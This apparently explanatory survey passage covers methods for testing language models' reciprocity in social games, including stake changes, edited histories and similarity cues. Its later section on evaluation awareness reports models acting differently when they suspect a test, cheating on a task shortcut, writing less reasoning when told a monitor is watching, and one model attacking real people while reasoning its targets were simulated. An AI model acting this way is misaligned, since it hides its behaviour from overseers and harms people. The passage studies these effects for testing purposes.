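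*Same Game, Different Story* (Gharagozlou, 2026) reanalysed an earlier study that compared business negotiations with sharing among friends, using 300 runs of each combination of model, game and story. The models' choices could change with the story even though the incentives did not. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, so the exact effects are mainly of historical interest.

Like wording, the size of the numbers can change how models behave. When Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by a constant, instructions to be selfish or cooperative sometimes had the opposite effect. With penalties below one unit, some models told to be selfish cooperated more than those told to be cooperative. They suggest a further control that describes each outcome only by its rank, such as best or second best. If the reversal disappeared, the numbers themselves would be responsible.

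### The same words with different stakes

A tester can also keep the story and change what is at stake. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this with a game about avoiding a climate disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, which is 20 each if split equally, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out all savings with a stated probability.

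At a risk of 10%, a group that contributes nothing keeps an average of 36 units per player, more than the 20 kept by a group that reaches the target. At a risk of 90%, a group that contributes nothing keeps an average of only 4. The two groups keep the same average at a risk of 50%. At zero risk, contributing lowers the player's own payoff and helps nobody, so generosity can't explain contributions.

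Copies of the same model played together. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive risk, and four of the five also contributed at zero risk. The researchers then replaced loaded phrases such as "climate account" with neutral ones. In a further version, they also told the agent to care only about its own final payoff. The table gives the average contribution per player.

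| Model | No risk, original wording | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, own payoff stated | 10% risk, own payoff stated | 90% risk, own payoff stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

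Moral language was not the main cause, since neutral wording changed little. Stating the goal stopped most of the pointless contributions, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then moved from a low contribution at low risk to a full share at high risk. The others seem to have had a default, such as paying an equal share of any target. (A player who strongly dislikes risk might also pay 20 units at a risk of 10%, but not at zero.)

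When the researchers asked them separately, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could usually identify which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk, yet they contributed almost the same amount at every level. Asking an agent about the risk therefore doesn't establish that it responds to the risk when it plays.

Huynh and colleagues also had each model play with five scripted partners. The models played optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all of those the best play was the equal share that the model would probably have contributed anyway. For all models but Grok 4.20, contributions depended mostly on the type of partner, which accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation across three fixed types, while the level of risk and its interaction with partner type accounted for at most 5%. But most of these responses to partners were not reciprocal. In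 the rounds when contributions could still matter, only Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more when its partners always contributed the maximum than when they gave nothing (14.2 units against 7.7).

Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept contributing after the outcome was certain. Grok wasted an average of 16.2 units per game when playing with the most generous partners. Arithmetic errors may explain some of this, because the prompt listed past contributions without the running total.

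Models do respond to incentives in other games. In *FAIRGAME*, all the models played more selfishly on average when the Prisoner's Dilemma had harsher payoffs and cooperated more when it had milder ones. A model that falls back on a default in one game may still respond to payoffs in another, so the tester has to vary the stakes in each game.

### New games and invented histories

Testers can try to prevent recall by inventing a game after a model's training has ended, but many have good reasons to use well-known games instead. Xie and colleagues deliberately built M3-BENCH from well-studied games because these have known solutions, isolate particular abilities and allow comparison with research on people. All of these advantages come from the existing literature, which a model may also have read.

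*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) shows how testers can create many new games. It uses 121 variants of noughts and crosses, most of which nobody had publicly proposed before. Models estimated each game's expected result and how much fun it would be, and the researchers compared their answers with those of over 450 people. This tests judgement about games rather than behaviour towards a partner. A similar approach could work for social games if the tester generated new rules and had a computer find the best response to each bot. Guo and colleagues changed hidden rules between episodes of two Melting Pot games, which serves a similar purpose because an agent can't learn from published advice which rules apply.

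But a game with new rules may still pose a familiar problem. A game about sharing irrigation pumps may have the same structure as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a model may recognise it, as GPT-4o did. Once a new game is published, later models can also train on it. Smith and colleagues kept the final Concordia scenarios from contestants behind a "veil of ignorance", but this can't protect the scenarios from models trained after their release.

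In text games, a tester can also easily change the history given to a language-model agent, because that history is only a record in its prompt. Liu and colleagues did this when they restored cooperation with invented records of past rounds. They told the model that its choices would affect the other player's later decisions, and had it answer with codes such as A0 and A1 instead of "cooperate" and "defect".

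The most useful edit for testing reciprocity changes only the partner's last move. The tester takes a real record, makes a second version with that move changed, and asks the agent for its next decision in each. Suppose the agent cooperates in 80 of 100 records when the partner has just cooperated, and in 50 of the same 100 when the partner has just defected. Nothing else in the record differs, so the difference of 30 percentage points is the effect of that move, not of the agent's habits or its opinion of the game. An agent that recites tit-for-tat from memory would also copy the last move, so the tester can combine the edit with neutral labels or flipped payoffs. It is also safer to start from games the agent really played, since a record full of moves it would never make may look fabricated.

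### Cooperating with a partner that seems similar

An agent may also cooperate because it expects its partner to think as it does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told agents how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. There was one round and no history, so agents could not be repaying their partner's earlier behaviour.

The researchers tested nine models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten samples for each decision. Without a similarity score, every model but GPT-4o defected almost every time, as modern models did in *CoopEval*. Six of the models always defected at 0% similarity but cooperated more as the score rose. Each began cooperating every time at a score between 60% and 80%, and continued to do so at higher scores. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of cases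 when similarity was 80%, and it never cooperated at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

A selfish agent can reason its way to cooperation if its partner is likely enough to make the same choice. In *CoopEval*, both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Let q be the probability that the partner makes the same choice as the agent, and assume that the partner otherwise defects, as the models usually did. Cooperating then earns 2q on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if q is above 1/2. If the partner otherwise does the opposite of what the agent does, defecting earns q + 3(1 − q) on average, and cooperating is better only if q is above 3/4.

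This reasoning is controversial because the agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's, but many models used it. In their written reasoning, they usually cited their own gain, seldom the welfare of both players, and they mentioned shared reasoning more often as the score rose. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random scores, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

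This makes self-play a poor test of reciprocity for language models. Two copies may cooperate because each infers that the other is probably like itself. In a repeated game, the history could strengthen that inference, since two players who have both cooperated have also behaved alike. The two explanations predict different moves after an agent has defected. If its partner also defected, tit-for-tat defects again, but an agent that judges similarity from the last round cooperates because the moves matched. If its partner cooperated, tit-for-tat cooperates and the similarity-based agent defects. On the measure from Han and colleagues that separates reciprocity from repetition, the similarity-based agent scores ½(1 + 0) − ½(0 + 1) = 0 for reciprocity, although it cooperates indefinitely with a copy of itself.

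A tester can also make the two signals conflict. One partner has a score of 95% but has defected in the last few rounds, and another has a score of 5% but has cooperated. An agent that prefers the first partner is not reciprocating.

### Agents that write down guesses about their partners

Hypothetical Minds, an agent design that Cross, Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, has a language model write several guesses about another player's strategy. The agent uses each guess to predict what that player will do next, gives more weight to guesses that predict well, and plans its own moves around the best one. In tests on a range of competitive, cooperative and mixed-motive Melting Pot games, it did better than earlier language-model agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

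If the agent writes down its guess about its partner's strategy, the tester can edit that guess. For example, the tester can replace "always defects" with "copies my last move", leave the record of play alone, and see whether the agent's choice changes. If it doesn't, the agent was probably not using the guess.

Even a correct guess may come from reading. A model that knows the usual list of strategies only needs to pick the closest match, and Melting Pot's bots are mostly on that list. A better test would use a bot with an unusual rule, such as defecting after every third time the agent cooperates. An agent that reasons from the bot's moves should learn to predict its defections, while one that relies on its reading may keep calling the bot a noisy tit-for-tat player.

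*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models in Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments reason instead of relying on memory. The models played against rival models and unpredictable opponents that no earlier tournament could have contained, and their written explanations changed as they noticed patterns in an opponent's play. This is reasonable evidence that they did not replay memorised games, but weaker evidence that they did not follow a memorised rule such as tit-for-tat, which works against any new opponent without reasoning about it. As with deception, the written explanation may not be what produced the move.

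### When the game looks like a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, or at least differently, than it would in ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user cheema, distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model can be good at recognising tests and still behave the same way when it believes it is in one.

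Recent figures on awareness range from almost zero to almost always, partly because they count different things:

| Models | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models in GT-HarmBench | Written reasoning that recognises a test and changes behaviour to pass it | 0.34% on average |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, in Anthropic's audits | Internal activity that links a belief in a test to an actual choice | 43% of transcripts |
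| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | The model considers whether somebody is evaluating it | 96% of episodes |

UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the Chinese news article that reported the 96% figure, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. None of these figures comes from a test of reciprocity with partner bots, but a game with numbered rounds and stated payoffs probably looks more like a test than most tasks do.

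The low figure from GT-HarmBench covers only what those models wrote. 凤凰网 also reports that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A current model could therefore suspect that it is being tested without mentioning it.

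Awareness matters to a tester only if it changes behaviour, and cheema points out that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures the effect on cheating in a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, and the large effect comes from a single task.

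Agents can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested, since an agent has less reason to treat a partner well if it thinks the partner is imaginary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation.

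In social games, it isn't clear what counts as passing the test. A model will cooperate if it treats the game as a test of kindness, and maximise its points if it treats it as a test of strategic skill. The tester should run the same game with and without a line that calls it a test, and compare how the agent responds to its partners' moves as well as how often it cooperates overall. Suppose an agent normally cooperates 90% of the time after its partner cooperates and 30% after its partner defects, and the added line raises these rates to 95% and 60%. The agent now cooperates more, but its reciprocity index, the difference between the two rates, has fallen from 0.60 to 0.35.

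A comparison like this measures only the effect of the added line. If the agent already suspects a test without the line, the two versions may give the same result even though suspicion affects both.

### People learn reciprocity from their culture too

On one view, it doesn't matter that a model learned to return favours from text, provided that it now returns them. Children also learn reciprocity from others, often long before they can explain the reasons for it, and we don't call their later behaviour recitation.

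The reply is right about where a habit comes from. It also weakens a common argument against language models, that their behaviour changes with the wording. *Framing the Game* (2025) cites several studies in which people's choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma also depended on how the experimenter presented it, so sensitivity to wording does not prove that a model is reciting what it has read.

But the reply doesn't show what the model has learned. Someone who has learned to repay kindness can recognise a kindness, even under an unfamiliar name, and should notice when the usual gesture has become harmful. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo failed to detect this in Ong's named game. They had learned that "cooperate" is the recommended opening, and they still followed that recommendation when the reason for it no longer applied.

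The models' response to changes in the stakes raises the same doubt. In the original human experiment with the climate game, cited by Huynh and colleagues, groups reached the target in half of the games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about the same amount at both levels. The human players had also learned about fairness from their culture, but they still responded to the risk.

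These comparisons are between recent models and people in an older experiment. Ong did not give people the flipped game, and they might do worse at it than expected, since someone who has played many ordinary Prisoner's Dilemmas could easily choose "cooperate" out of habit. Testing people on the flipped game would show how much of the models' failure is specific to models.
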